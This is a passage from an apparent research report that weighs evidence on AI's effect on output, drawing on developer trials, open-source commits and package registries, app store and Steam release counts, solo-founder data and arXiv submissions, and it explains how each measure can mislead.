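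That result shows less than the paper's title suggests, because the merge rate had almost no room to rise. Before Fable 5's release, about 93% of its later users' pull requests were already being merged. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the programmers who opened them had merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. Programmers who approve their own work will merge most of it whichever model wrote it.

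Hua's count of finished work is more informative. Developers who switched to a newer Claude model merged 2.4% more pull requests in the following week than those who didn't switch, with an interval from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more. This makes a large immediate jump unlikely. It is still compatible with METR's 1.8, since developers with a better model may take on harder problems and submit the same number of changes, and one week is a short time to learn what a new model can do. If both results are right, pull request counts alone would not show the improvement METR measured.

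### Using these figures to interpret a footprint

The table applies the adoption identity to the main estimates, with the identity's usual assumptions and the added assumption that people spend all the time they save making more of the same thing.

| Evidence | Uplift, u | Change in total output if 25% use AI | Change if 75% use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial, early 2025 (Becker and colleagues) | 0.84 | −4% | −12% |
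| Trial, late 2025, new developers (METR) | 1.04 | +1% | +3% |
| Trial, late 2025, returning developers (METR) | 1.22 | +5% | +16% |
| Merged pull requests, early 2026 (Murphy-Hill and colleagues) | 1.24 | +6% | +18% |
| Self-reported value, early 2026 (METR) | 1.4 to 2 | +10% to +25% | +30% to +75% |
| Self-reported speed, early 2026 (METR) | 3 | +50% | +150% |

The estimates vary too widely to predict the effect on real-world output, partly because the rows measure different things. The trials measured how long developers took on tasks they had chosen beforehand, which is close to speed uplift. The Microsoft study counted pull requests, so its figure is the natural one for interpreting other counts of pull requests, but not counts of commits or releases, which rose by very different amounts among the GitHub developers Demirer and colleagues studied.

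The measurements are also out of date by the time anyone can use them. The first trial tested models that developers stopped using long ago, and the Microsoft data end in April 2026, before Fable 5 existed. Anyone explaining a rise in output in late 2026 has to guess how much u has grown since. METR's figure of 1.8 between two models suggests u may have grown a lot on some tasks.

These figures are more useful for checking explanations than for making predictions. Suppose the number of new apps doubles in a year when a quarter of developers use AI. If uplift alone caused the rise, u would have to be 5, which is more than any of these studies measured or the median developer claims. A researcher should then look for another cause, such as new store rules, spam or first-time app makers. Nearly all participants already wrote software for a living or for research, so the studies provide no estimate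 of how much newcomers might add.

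## Open-source software: commits, packages and contributions

Trials and surveys of programmers cover a few thousand people at a time, most of whom chose to take part. Open-source software, which anyone may read, reuse and change, provides a public record of work by millions of people who did not have to volunteer for a study. GitHub alone has more than 180 million developers and 395 million public repositories (project folders with their full history), according to Demirer and colleagues. If AI has made programmers much more productive, these records should show some sign of it.

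AI's effect appears sooner in some counts than in others. AI can raise the number of commits as soon as someone uses it in a public project. For a pull request, the project's maintainers usually have to review the change and merge it, which means adding it to the main version. A package is code bundled so that other programmers can install it with one command, usually from a public library called a registry, such as PyPI for Python or crates.io for Rust. A new package appears there only when someone has made something that seems useful to others, named it and uploaded it. Each later version is a release.

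Much of the software that people make is never published as a package. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) cites the 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Of the 13,338 respondents who described the software they build in-house, 77.3% make small scripts and 63.0% make internal tools for their team. AI could double the supply of both without adding any packages to a registry.

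### The missing shovelware

In September 2025, Judge (2025) argued in *Where's the Shovelware?* that if AI had brought developers the extraordinary gains they claimed, there should have been a flood of new apps, websites and games, including shovelware (low-quality software produced in bulk). He charted new software releases and found them "flat at best". He concluded that nobody was shipping more than before.

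Judge had been an early fan of AI coding until he read about METR's first trial, in which programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. For six weeks he ran a version of the trial on himself. He estimated how long each task would take by hand, tossed a coin to decide whether to use AI, and timed the work. He was a median of 21% slower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and he reckoned he would need another four months of data to tell whether AI was speeding him up or slowing him down.

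The flat charts he relies on are good evidence that tenfold gains were rare, but very weak evidence about moderate ones. If one developer in twenty had been releasing ten times as much software, the total would have risen by 45%, which would almost certainly have shown in the charts. If one developer in five had been releasing 30% more, the rise Demirer and colleagues later found among developers who had adopted every kind of AI coding tool, the total would have risen by 6%, which is easy to miss in a noisy series.

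Much of Judge's data also stopped around March or April 2025, just as the tools became useful, as Searls (2025) pointed out within days in *I've got your shovelware right here*. Steam was a poor place to look in any case. Paf (2025), in a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN titled *We should be seeing 10,000 Tetris clones on Steam*, asked whether anyone would notice more junk when there was so much already. Another reader answered that Steam had filled up with shovelware well before the AI boom, after it relaxed its vetting. Santo found Judge's question compelling but not convincing when it first appeared. Five months later he published a follow-up, *The shovelware cometh* (Santo, 2026), whose title suggests he thought the shovelware was arriving.

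### Python packages: a null result and its update

Gallagher and Dimmendaal, of the research lab Answer.AI, made the same argument with better data in *So where are all the AI apps?* (12 March 2026). They studied PyPI, which is large, public and consistent over time. They first plotted the number of new packages each month and found no visible change after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The spikes in the plot came from floods of spam and malware.

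Since anybody can upload a trivial package, Gallagher and Dimmendaal then looked at packages that people use. They grouped the 15,000 most downloaded packages of December 2025 by year of first upload and calculated the median number of releases in each year of a package's life. In their first year, packages first uploaded in 2014 had a median of 6 releases, those from 2019 had 10, and those uploaded after ChatGPT's release had 13. The rise began too early for AI to explain all of it, and they suspect that tools for automatic testing and publishing caused much of it. Packages also get fewer updates as they age, and AI had not changed that.

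One difference was large. When a language model sorted the popular packages by subject, those about AI, such as tools for building on top of language models, had 21 to 26 releases a year, against about 10 for the others. Perhaps people who write AI software are better at using AI. Or perhaps investors were paying more people to write it, since the sample has more than six other packages for each AI package created in 2021, but fewer than two for each one created in 2024. The data can't distinguish these explanations. The second matters for anyone reading AI capability from software output, because it would mean that AI caused the rise by attracting money, and that the rise would have happened even if AI were no help with programming.

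The study was unlikely to detect much effect from coding agents, which spread during 2025. A package from late 2025 had little time to become one of the 15,000 most popular by December, and most of the year of releases it examined, which ended in 2025, came before the better agents arrived. This does not undermine its main conclusion that developers as a whole were not ten times as productive. But its finding that package creation was flat was out of date within a month. In April the two reported, in a note beginning "something changed since we published this", that people had created more than 25,000 new packages in March 2026, the month of publication, nearly twice as many as in March 2025.

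### Four registries and a twentyfold rise

A single month's count could reflect another spam flood. Malo and colleagues (October 2026) used more months of data from four registries and applied rules to remove packages that nobody came back to. They fitted a trend to the logarithm of each monthly count and let its slope change twice, first after ChatGPT's release and again in February 2025, when Anthropic previewed Claude Code. The table gives the change in each registry's yearly growth factor. For example, if a count had been growing by 10% a year, a change of 1.20 would mean it was now growing by 32%, because 1.10 × 1.20 = 1.32.

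| Registry (language) | Packages counted | Change after ChatGPT | Further change after coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI (Python) | Those with a second release within 90 days | 0.86 | 1.20 |
| crates.io (Rust) | Those with more than one version | 0.82 | 3.31 |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | Those still listed | 1.11 | 2.34 |
| Packagist (PHP) | Additions minus removals | 0.94 | 1.74 |

Growth slowed on three of the four registries in the two years after ChatGPT, when programmers could already paste code from a chatbot, then sped up on all four. This fits the idea that output responds when AI takes over more of the job, since an agent can also run the tests and prepare the upload. But the slowdown coincided with a slump in hiring, and Malo and colleagues list hiring, interest rates, American tax rules for software development, spam and changes in registry policy as rival explanations. They also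 tried moving the second break, set at February 2025, by up to six months in either direction. Growth still sped up, but the best-fitting date differed between registries, so the data don't identify February 2025 as the turning point.

Pushes to GitHub, in which a programmer uploads one or more commits, were 80% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, after growing by an average of 15% a year. Pushes rose in 99% of the 184 economies in the data. Part of the increase came from new accounts. GitHub gained 13.7 million developer accounts that quarter, compared with an average of 5.9 million a quarter in 2023 and 2024, and some of those people were presumably new to programming. On the forum Hacker News, posts in which people show something they have made rose from 823 a month in early 2022 to 3,846 a month over the past year.

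Malo and colleagues found 16.46 million commits crediting an AI tool on GitHub in September 2026, 19.8 times as many as a search for September 2025 returned. Claude Code accounted for 87%. All pushes rose by only 80% in the year to early 2026, which suggests that most of the AI-credited commits replaced ones that people would have typed themselves. Some of the rise may also come from programmers who already used agents and had started to leave the credit line in.

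### How researchers detect agent-written code, and miss it

An agent can leave several kinds of trace, including a credit line. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched for four kinds in World of Code, an archive of more than 180 million repositories. The examples come from the archive's December 2024 snapshot.

| Trace | Example | What the search found |
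|---|---|---|
| The agent commits from its own account | OpenHands | 7,972 commits |
| A standard phrase in the commit message | Replit | 385,668 commits |
| A tag after the programmer's name | Aider | 25,215 commits by 355 programmers |
| Only a settings file in the project | GitHub Copilot | 92,276 projects, but under 0.5% of commits |

A search for any one trace misses most of the activity. In the October 2025 snapshot, Claude Code's own account had made 28,154 commits. Adding the commits whose messages named it brought the total to 850,157, 30 times as many. Even that is a minimum, because a programmer can delete the credit line or paste the agent's code into their own commit. Putting such an undercount into the adoption identity makes AI look rarer and more powerful than it is.

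Which agents researchers find also depends on where they look. A separate dataset of pull requests contains 814,522 from OpenAI's Codex and only 5,137 from Claude Code, whereas Khosravani and Mockus found 843 commits from Codex and 850,157 from Claude Code. This is mostly because Codex usually works through pull requests, while Claude Code commits directly. Many projects squash a pull request into a single new commit when they merge it, which removes the agent's signature. The kind of work also differs between the two sources. For Devin, which leaves traces in both, new features made up 45% of pull requests but 21% of commits, and fixes made up 27% of pull requests but 46% of commits.

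Small choices in the search affect the count of agent commits far more than false matches do. Khosravani and Mockus's first pattern for Replit matched 4 commits in the October 2025 snapshot, and the corrected one matched 312,705. When they checked 495 detections by hand, those based on agents' own accounts were all correct, while those based on message phrases were correct 75% of the time in one snapshot and 90.5% in the next. Some of the errors in the name search were people called Claude. Khosravani and Mockus also saw commits by both agents and people fall by about half in April 2026 because the archive had not finished collecting that month's data, so anyone looking only at agents' commits would have mistaken the gap for a collapse.

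Different searches show AI-credited commits rising from about the same time. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), which collected 302,600 commits credited to five AI assistants in 6,299 repositories, also shows a sharp increase from mid-2025. But estimates of the monthly total differ, with Khosravani and Mockus counting a little over 320,000 agent commits a month at the peak between December 2025 and March 2026, while the figures from Malo and colleagues imply about 830,000 as early as September 2025.

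### From commits to releases

Demirer and colleagues avoid part of this problem by starting with individual developers whose adoption dates they know, partly from Microsoft's private records. These developers' gains were larger in commits than in releases, and larger still in lines of code. Agents that work alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741%, commits by 109%, pull requests by 65%, projects per developer by 26%, and releases by 20%.

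These percentages are averages of each developer's own change, so they overstate the effect on total commits. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined total rises by only 11%. This matters here because commits rose by 217% with these agents among the least active quarter of developers, against 62% among the most active quarter.

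GitHub's totals fit the same pattern. Merged pull requests and new public repositories both followed a roughly straight line from 2019 to 2024, then rose above it from early 2025. The rise was larger for pull requests. Demirer and colleagues also found more new programs in the main app marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used them in their first three months. Either the extra programs are worse or users have no attention to spare for them, and the data don't show which.

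The most direct evidence on capability comes from Demirer and colleagues, who followed developers who took up Claude Code in the first three weeks after its release. The gain in their commits declined and settled while Anthropic's Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were the best models behind the tool, then climbed sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Adoption can't explain the climb, because these developers were already using the tool. Growing skill with the tool seems a less likely explanation, because developers who took up GitHub's autocomplete in mid-2022, when the model behind it stayed the same for months, showed no such increase after the initial burst. Some of the gain may come from improvements to the software around the model.

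The Craft suite, described by Malo and colleagues, shows how much commit counts can overstate finished work. It is an attempt to reimplement 12 commercial programs, including Photoshop, Excel and AutoCAD. In 12 days of public work in autumn 2026, it received 11,760 commits and grew to 2.6 million lines of Rust, and at least 61% of the commits credit an AI. In the project's own roadmaps, the median program is rated 50% ready for real work. By every count in this section, the suite would look like a great success. It is impressive evidence of what agents can produce, but one would also expect half-finished programs like these if code had become easier to write but software had not become easier to finish.

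### Quality, and the load on maintainers

In those same 12 days, 2,075 people from outside the Craft project reported problems and 876 opened pull requests. The maintainers who read these submissions are the main check on the quality of open-source code, and their decisions provide some evidence of that quality.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) covers 9,428 pull requests that agents wrote for 489 fairly popular Python projects up to November 2025. Projects merged 7,293 of them, or 77%. The rate was 90% for Codex, 76% for Claude Code, 69% for GitHub Copilot, 54% for Cursor and 38% for Devin. Codex wrote almost two-thirds of the requests, and without it the overall rate falls to about 55%. An overall merge rate can therefore rise or fall merely because one agent becomes more popular. The differences between agents don't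 necessarily reflect skill either. Copilot's agent, for example, puts its work into a draft pull request before the developer has reviewed it, so its failures are recorded, whereas a programmer who reads the code first can discard a bad attempt without leaving a record.

Merge rates also stayed fairly stable over each project's period of agent use, although models improved considerably during 2025. Better agents probably get harder tasks, which would keep the rate level. Merge rates can also miss refusals. If a project bans agent-written changes or accepts contributions only from people it knows, the changes it would have rejected never become rejected pull requests. Tighter limits on submissions would then raise the merge rate when maintainers were most overwhelmed.

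Merged agent code seems to hold up reasonably well. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with as many by people and found that the agents' changes introduced bugs about as often or less often, with most differences too small to be statistically significant. Khosravani and Mockus found that programmers undid 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of people's commits in the same projects. Programmers also undid Aider's commits less often than people's, but OpenHands' commits more often (1.4% against 1.0%). Both studies miss some bad code, because reviewers had already removed the worst of the pull requests and programmers undo a commit only when they notice that something is wrong with it.

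Slower damage is harder to see in either measure. Malo and colleagues cite a study by He and colleagues in which projects that adopted Cursor sped up at first but were left with lastingly more complex code, which is harder to change. They also cite Song and colleagues, who found that an AI assistant brought open-source projects more contributions but also more coordination work. A count of this month's commits doesn't measure the added complexity or coordination work.

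AI may also weaken the exchange between users and maintainers. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) argues that when an AI chooses and installs packages, users have less direct contact with the projects, and that many maintainers get their reward through such contact. The clearest sign of a similar withdrawal comes from Stack Overflow, where programmers used to help each other in public. Malo and colleagues report that new questions fell from an average of 112,934 a month in 2022 to 986 in September 2026. Questions had already dropped by 36.7% between 2017 and 2022, so AI is not the whole cause. An analyst who looked only for increases in output would miss AI's part in this decline.

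Bug reports could be a more direct test of capability than any of these, because a maintainer who tries to reproduce a reported bug soon learns whether the report was correct. Like any output count, the number of AI-written reports would rise with adoption and with false alarms. The share that maintainers confirm would be much more informative, as long as they still have time to check.

### Which measure tracks capability best

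The count of AI-credited commits has changed the most and is the weakest guide to capability. It is the product of the number of users, how much each one uses an agent, and how often the credit line is kept. If the developer of a popular agent changed its settings so that commits no longer carried the line, the count would drop sharply overnight, though the agent would be just as capable.

New packages are a better indicator if one screens out abandoned ones, and anyone can count them from public data. But programmers in all four languages had access to the same AI models in the same months, and the yearly growth factor more than tripled on crates.io while it rose by a fifth on PyPI. Most of that gap must come from something other than model quality, such as who writes Rust and how quickly they took up agents. Screening also delays the count, because Malo and colleagues' rule for PyPI can't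 classify a package until 90 days after it appears.

The best of these measures tracks the commits of a fixed group of developers as new models arrive, as Demirer and colleagues did for early adopters of Claude Code. It holds adoption constant and responds quickly, but it measures only how much code people write with a model. The smaller rise in releases is a better guide to what they finish.

The study will also become harder to repeat, because its comparison group is developers from a year earlier, who must not have been using agents. Someone who adopted agents in mid-2025 is compared with developers in mid-2024, before agents spread, but someone who adopts them in late 2026 would be compared with developers in late 2025, when many were already using them.

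## New apps and solo founders

Most commits and packages are only parts of a larger program. An app has to work as a whole, and somebody has to design it, build it, get it past a store's reviewers, advertise it and answer complaints. Few people are good at all of these, which is one reason founders look for partners. If people working alone with AI regularly matched teams of five, AI would have to be doing most of the partners' work, and the share s in the bottleneck formula would be close to 1.

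One solo founder's success proves little, because a few people succeeded alone before AI. Eric Barone made the game *Stardew Valley* by himself over more than four years, and it sold millions of copies after its release in 2016. The useful measures are how often solo founders succeed and how long they take. Solo founders are also hard to identify, since a founder with no employees may still pay freelancers, an advertising agency and a lawyer.

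No source directly counts people who build apps alone with AI. Analytics firms estimate the number of new apps by monitoring store listings, which rarely show how many people built an app. Founder counts come from company registers, from software that start-ups use to track their shares, and from websites where makers list their own products. Almost none of these sources record whether the founder used AI.

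### The App Store's fall and rise

The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimates that the number of new apps a year in Apple's App Store fell by 48% between 2016 and 2024, according to The Information. The number then rose by 30% in 2025, and the 235,800 new apps in the first quarter of 2026 were 84% more than a year earlier. By the end of June, the year's total was almost 560,000, according to TechSpot (2026). Appfigures, a rival firm, reports a similar trend in *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year*.

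| Year | Sensor Tower | Appfigures |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 890,000 | over 1 million |
| 2018 | | 474,000 |
| 2022 | 420,000 | 434,000 |
| 2023 | | 424,000 |
| 2024 | about 460,000 | 448,000 |
| 2025 | nearly 600,000 | 557,000 |
| First half of 2026 | almost 560,000 | |

The Sensor Tower figure for 2024 is calculated from the percentages above. For 2025, Appfigures reports growth of 24% and Sensor Tower 30%. Appfigures published its count in early December, and if it covers only the year to that point, the same pace would have given about 600,000 for the full year. But The Decoder's *Vibe coding may be behind a 60 percent spike* cites a chart by the investment firm a16z that also shows 24% growth for the year and lists Sensor Tower as a data source, so the gap may have another cause. The firms nearly agree for early 2026. Tech Edition's *App store growth surges as AI tools fuel new wave*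 (2026) reports that Appfigures estimated first-quarter growth on Apple's store at 80%.

Growth also sped up. The same a16z chart shows that new apps in December 2025 were up 60% from a year earlier. Subtracting the first quarter from the half-year total leaves about 324,000 new apps for the second quarter of 2026, more than twice the number a year earlier. The timing fits the arrival of better coding agents in late 2025. Appfigures also credits the success of subscriptions and apps that spread through TikTok, but neither was new enough to explain a doubling in a few months.

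In the earlier fall, the number of new apps more than halved between 2016 and 2018 by Appfigures' count, even though developers' tools did not get worse. Appfigures attributes the fall to crowded categories and the difficulty of getting noticed. Apple also tightened its rules in 2017 against apps made from commercial templates. If the count can halve for such reasons, it can also double for reasons other than better AI, and developers had already released apps at the 2016 rate without AI.

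Downloads have barely grown. Mendes (2026), in *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*, reports that they rose by 2% in the half-year when new apps doubled, and TechSpot reports a 3% rise for 2025. This matches the flat total use that Demirer and colleagues found across four marketplaces. But total downloads are a poor test of the new apps' quality, because they depend mostly on how many people own iPhones and how many apps each person wants. An excellent new budgeting app may simply replace an old one. Still, if most of the new apps were excellent, people would probably try more of them.

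Store counts also miss software that people build for themselves. Malo and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026, with 1,719 responses from 97 countries. In it, 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the tool with coding agents. For example, a hospital that builds its own rota planner adds nothing to the App Store and may reduce sales of the planners already there.

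### When reviewers become the bottleneck

Apple has to approve every app before it can appear in the App Store. Small game studios told Mobilegamer.biz that by autumn 2026 approvals had stretched from a day or two to weeks in some cases (*App Store review times are being dragged down*, 2026). One studio had waited more than a week for Apple to approve five apps that Google had approved within 24 hours. Apple replied that reviews took 1.5 days on average, that it was putting updates to existing apps first, and that some new apps took longer because they needed extra scrutiny. If many new apps are waiting for approval, the number released in late 2026 will understate how many people finished one.

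Apple also disclosed that it had processed an average of 378,000 submissions a week over the previous 12 weeks. That figure includes updates, so it is not comparable with the counts above. In the first half, about 21,500 new apps reached the store each week, equal to 6% of Apple's submissions figure.

New releases have grown more slowly on Google Play than on Apple's App Store, despite Google's faster reviews. By Appfigures' count, first-quarter releases rose by 60% across both stores and by 80% on Apple's, so Google Play's growth must have been below 60%. Developers for both stores have the same AI models, but since late 2023 Google has required new personal accounts to test an app with a group of users for two weeks before publishing it. Coding agents can't shorten that test, which may be one reason for the slower growth.

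### Steam, where developers disclose AI

Steam, the largest store for PC games, has an advantage over the phone stores because its owner, Valve, has since January 2024 required developers to disclose AI-generated content on a game's page. The counts below come from the tracking site SteamDB, as reported in GamesRadar+'s *Valve doesn't want to talk about it*.

| Year | New games | With AI disclosure | Without |
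|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 18,409 | 2,215 | 16,194 |
| 2025 | 21,170 | 4,677 | 16,493 |
| 2026, to 1 December | 29,554 | 12,311 | 17,243 |

Games with a disclosure account for 91% of the increase since 2024. AI did not necessarily cause all of that increase, because a studio that would have released its game anyway moves from the last column to the one before it if it now uses AI for the artwork. On the other hand, Output Lag's *Steam released 5,253 games in November* (2026) notes that the form covers only AI content that players see or hear. A game that a coding agent programmed from start to finish needs no disclosure if a person drew the art and wrote the text.

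That gap may matter a lot in the latest figures. Steam released 2,887 games in September, 3,765 in October and 5,253 in November, which is more than in all of 2016. Of November's games, 2,790 disclosed AI and 2,463 did not. Games without a disclosure averaged about 1,480 a month in the first ten months of the year, so this group jumped too, by two-thirds. Coding agents could explain that, and so could developers who ignore the disclosure form. Part of the jump could also be a backlog clearing, since Valve has reported significant delays in its reviews.

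The share of new Steam games that disclose AI use has grown faster than one forecast. In *Three years of AI on Steam*, the blogger fragwyz collected data on all 53,597 games released between July 2023 and July 2026 and projected that the share would pass half in 2027 or 2028. It reached 53% in November 2026, though it is 41% for the year so far.

fragwyz also checked how the games did. To allow for older games having had more time to sell, he or she compared games from the same month. AI-disclosed games reached 100 reviews, which corresponds to roughly 3,000 sales, at only about 55% of the rate of other games, and that ratio had not improved in two years. But launches of AI-disclosed games more than doubled between 2024 and 2025 alone, so the number of moderately successful ones probably rose too. The average game did not get better relative to the rest, even though the models did. Newcomers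 could be the reason: each improvement in AI may bring in people with less experience of making games, and their weaker games would offset the gains of everyone else.

Most new games find almost no audience, with or without AI. According to Alinea Analytics, a firm cited by GamesRadar+, only 17% of the 11,127 games, demos and add-ons released in November ever had more than ten people playing at once. By fragwyz's estimate, the top 1% of games earn about 94% of revenue, so one hit can change AI's share of sales for a whole quarter.

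GaugeDB's *Steam games with AI disclosures* puts the share of games disclosing AI use at 20.1% for 2025, against 22.1% from SteamDB's counts, and leaves out adult-only games because their pages require a login. Developers can also add a disclosure after release, so counts for past years can still rise. fragwyz found that 22% of AI-disclosed games with significant revenue had added theirs late, many of them around the time Valve rewrote its policy in January 2026.

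### Solo launches on Product Hunt

Neither store records team size, but Product Hunt does. On this website, people present new digital products, list everyone who made them, and compete for a daily ranking based mainly on users' votes. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (Kim, Kang and Song, 2026) analyses 160,143 launches there up to July 2025. Launches rose by 40% between 2022 and 2023.

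To separate AI's effect on solo founders from other influences on launches, the study used difference-in-differences, with teams as the comparison group. Suppose solo launches rise from 100 to 260 while team launches rise from 100 to 140. Whatever lifted both groups, such as the site becoming more popular, presumably accounts for the rise to 140. Solo launches are 86% higher than that (260/140 = 1.86), which is the size of the effect the study found for 2025, compared with 2022. The effect was 10% in 2023 and 23% in 2024, so most of it appeared in 2025, when coding agents arrived, although the study treats ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as the turning point.

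The method assumes that the two groups would have grown equally without AI. Solo launches had already gained about 10% on team launches between 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and Kim and colleagues attribute this to unusual figures in three months of 2021. The 2023 result is no larger than that earlier shift, so it is weak evidence of an AI effect, but the 2025 result is far larger. Teams use AI too, so the 86% measures how much more AI helped solo founders than teams and excludes the gain the two groups shared.

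The share of solo founders grew most in categories that teams used to dominate, such as financial technology and subscription software. This is the study's best evidence that AI can substitute for a partner, but the share also had less room to grow in categories where nearly everyone already worked alone.

The study's other results are less favorable to solo founders. The proportion of their products not updated within a year rose from 95.1% to 97%. Teams' share of places in the daily top ten rose from 49.7% to 53.0%, and teams of more than five gained the most. Teams lost share outside the top ranks, though the paper gives the overall fall as two percentage points in one place and 15 in another. The discrepancy seems to come from its ranking table, which includes only 22,405 of the roughly 53,000 launches from before ChatGPT.

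A ranking can't show whether products have improved overall, because ten products fill the ten places each day even if every launch is twice as good as it was in 2022. The shift towards teams is evidence that, up to mid-2025, AI had not removed their advantage over solo founders in reaching the very top. Most of the coding agents behind the 2026 App Store and Steam figures came out after that.

### Company registrations in China

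Registering a company takes more commitment than posting a product. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI as "Co-founder"*, studied all 12.8 million firms that registered in China from 2021 to 2024, excluding the household businesses that many self-employed people run. They divided the country into hexagons of about 5 square kilometres and took an AI patent application filed there between 2010 and 2019 as a sign that local people knew about the technology. About 6% of the hexagons had such an application. They compared these with other hexagons in the same city before and after ChatGPT's release.

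The hexagons with AI patents each gained about five more new firms a quarter than the others, which adds up to 51,000 firms a quarter, or 6.0% of all new firms in the country. All of the increase came from small firms, with registered capital under 1 million yuan (about $140,000), while registrations of larger firms fell. The new firms had fewer shareholders and smaller founding teams, and more of their founders were first-time founders.

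ChatGPT was released within weeks of the end of China's strict Covid controls. Comparing hexagons within one city removes the effect of the city reopening, but a business district full of technology companies might have recovered faster than a housing estate across town. Cai and colleagues partly address this by repeating the test with patents unrelated to AI, where the effect largely vanishes. A company law that China passed in December 2023 might also explain why firms look smaller on the register. It requires shareholders to pay in the capital they have promised within five years, so founders have a reason to promise less even if their work is the same.

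The 6.0% estimate also depends on the assumption that AI had no effect in the hexagons without patents. If people there also used chatbots to start firms, the true figure is higher. If founders merely set up in one hexagon instead of the next, it is lower.

### American business statistics and Carta

The usual official source for the United States is the Census Bureau's Business Formation Statistics, which counts applications for the tax number that employers need. Applications rose from 3.5 million in 2019 to 5.4 million in 2021 and were at 5.5 million in 2023. Nearly all of that rise came before ChatGPT, so any effect of AI has to be separated from an unexplained pandemic boom. The series also misses many solo founders, because a self-employed person without staff can usually file taxes under a personal number, and it includes many people who apply but never start trading.

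Carta, a company whose software tracks who owns a start-up's shares, has data on a different group. Its customers are mostly companies that have investors or hope to get them, so consultants, shopkeepers and people who live off a small app are missing. The share of new start-ups in its records with a solo founder rose from about 24% in 2019 to about 36% in the first half of 2025. Even in this group, solo founders started 35% of the companies formed in 2024 but only 17% of those that raised venture capital that year. Investors have long preferred teams, so the gap may reflect that preference as much as the quality of the companies.

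### The billion-dollar company of one

In an interview published in early 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he and other technology executives had a betting pool on the year when one person would build a billion-dollar company. At a developer conference in May 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was asked when the first billion-dollar company with a single human employee would appear. He answered 2026, with 70% to 80% confidence.

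People often cite two companies as evidence for the forecast of a one-person company worth $1 billion, but neither meets it. Maor Shlomo built Base44, a service that makes apps from written descriptions, largely by himself and sold it to the website company Wix in June 2025 for about $80 million. By then it had a few employees, and the price was less than a tenth of the forecast value. Medvi, which sells weight-loss drugs online, is closer. The New York Times reported in April 2026 that its founder, Matthew Gallagher, was running it with AI tools and one employee, his brother, and expected $1.8 billion in sales that year. But Medvi has two people and relies on outside firms for doctors, pharmacies and delivery, and the $1.8 billion is expected yearly sales, not the company's value.

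A company that did meet it would be weaker evidence of AI capability than it sounds, because small teams were already building companies worth $1 billion or more without modern AI. Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook agreed to buy it for $1 billion in 2012, or $77 million per employee. WhatsApp had about 55 when Facebook agreed to pay $19 billion in 2014, or $345 million per employee. Small teams could do this because software costs almost nothing to copy and investors pay for growth.

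### Telling easier entry from greater capability

The number of new apps and the share of solo founders mostly reflect easier entry, meaning that more people can start something. They are weaker evidence of greater capability, which here means that one person can achieve what used to take several.

Survival is a slightly better measure, but it takes years to observe, and AI can distort it by making weak businesses cheaper to keep open. Top rankings change within a day and filter out junk, but for the reason given above they show only who is ahead.

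Revenue per person comes closest, because it can rise for everyone at once and customers have to pay for the result. It needs two corrections. One is to subtract what the company pays suppliers. Two people who sell $10 million of goods and pay $9 million to factories and advertising platforms contribute $500,000 each, a tenth of the raw figure of $5 million. The other is to count freelancers as people, because otherwise a founder with one employee could double the figure by replacing that employee with a contractor.

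Averages still mislead when many newcomers arrive. Suppose 1,000 people start companies alone in one year and 50 of them each earn $1 million after those subtractions within two years. Later, AI raises the number of founders to 3,000 a year, and 90 succeed. The success rate has fallen from 5% to 3%, but the number of successful founders has risen by 80%. Some of the extra 40 may be capable people who would always have succeeded but used to prefer a salary. Following the same founders from one company to the next would exclude these newcomers from the comparison. Cai and colleagues did this with repeat founders in China and found that they started smaller companies after ChatGPT's release, but the registration records they used do not include those companies' later earnings.

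## Research: papers posted and problems solved

Many scientists post papers online as soon as they have written them, so the number of papers posted is an output count, much like the one app developers leave. Mathematicians and computer scientists also have thousands of open problems on record, and when someone solves one, others can check the solution. Solutions to the most stubborn of these problems are hard results.

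### Submissions to arXiv

arXiv is the largest website for preprints, which are papers that scientists share before a journal has reviewed them. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. That is growth of about 10% a year for eight years, then 40% a year for two. At the old rate arXiv would have received about 24,700 papers in September 2026, so the actual number was 63% above the trend. By the adoption identity, AI could account for all of the excess if every author used it and became 1.63 times as productive, or if 60% of authors used it and became 2.05 times as productive.

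AI probably doesn't account for all of it, at least not as a tool. It is also a fashionable subject, and a paper about AI may owe nothing to AI's help. 闻 (2026) reports that submissions to arXiv's section on artificial intelligence grew more than sixfold in two years, while arXiv as a whole doubled. (Gault (2026) applies the sixfold figure to all of computer science, but that subject already made up well over a fifth of arXiv, so its growth alone would then have more than doubled the total.)

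Boboris also reports a sharp rise in submissions per author, so newcomers can't be the whole explanation either. But a few people can raise that average, and Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blames "a relatively small proportion of authors" for much of the low-quality work, in a statement that Gault quotes. arXiv's volunteer moderators are seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more salami papers, in which researchers split one study into several articles.

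On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. A rejected paper still counts towards the limit. Submissions rose anyway, to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, compared with the roughly 3% a month implied by growth of 40% a year, so the cap had no visible effect on the total. Heavy submitters may never have accounted for much of the total. They may also have got round the cap by taking turns with their co-authors, since it applies only to the person who submits a paper, as the science blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out.

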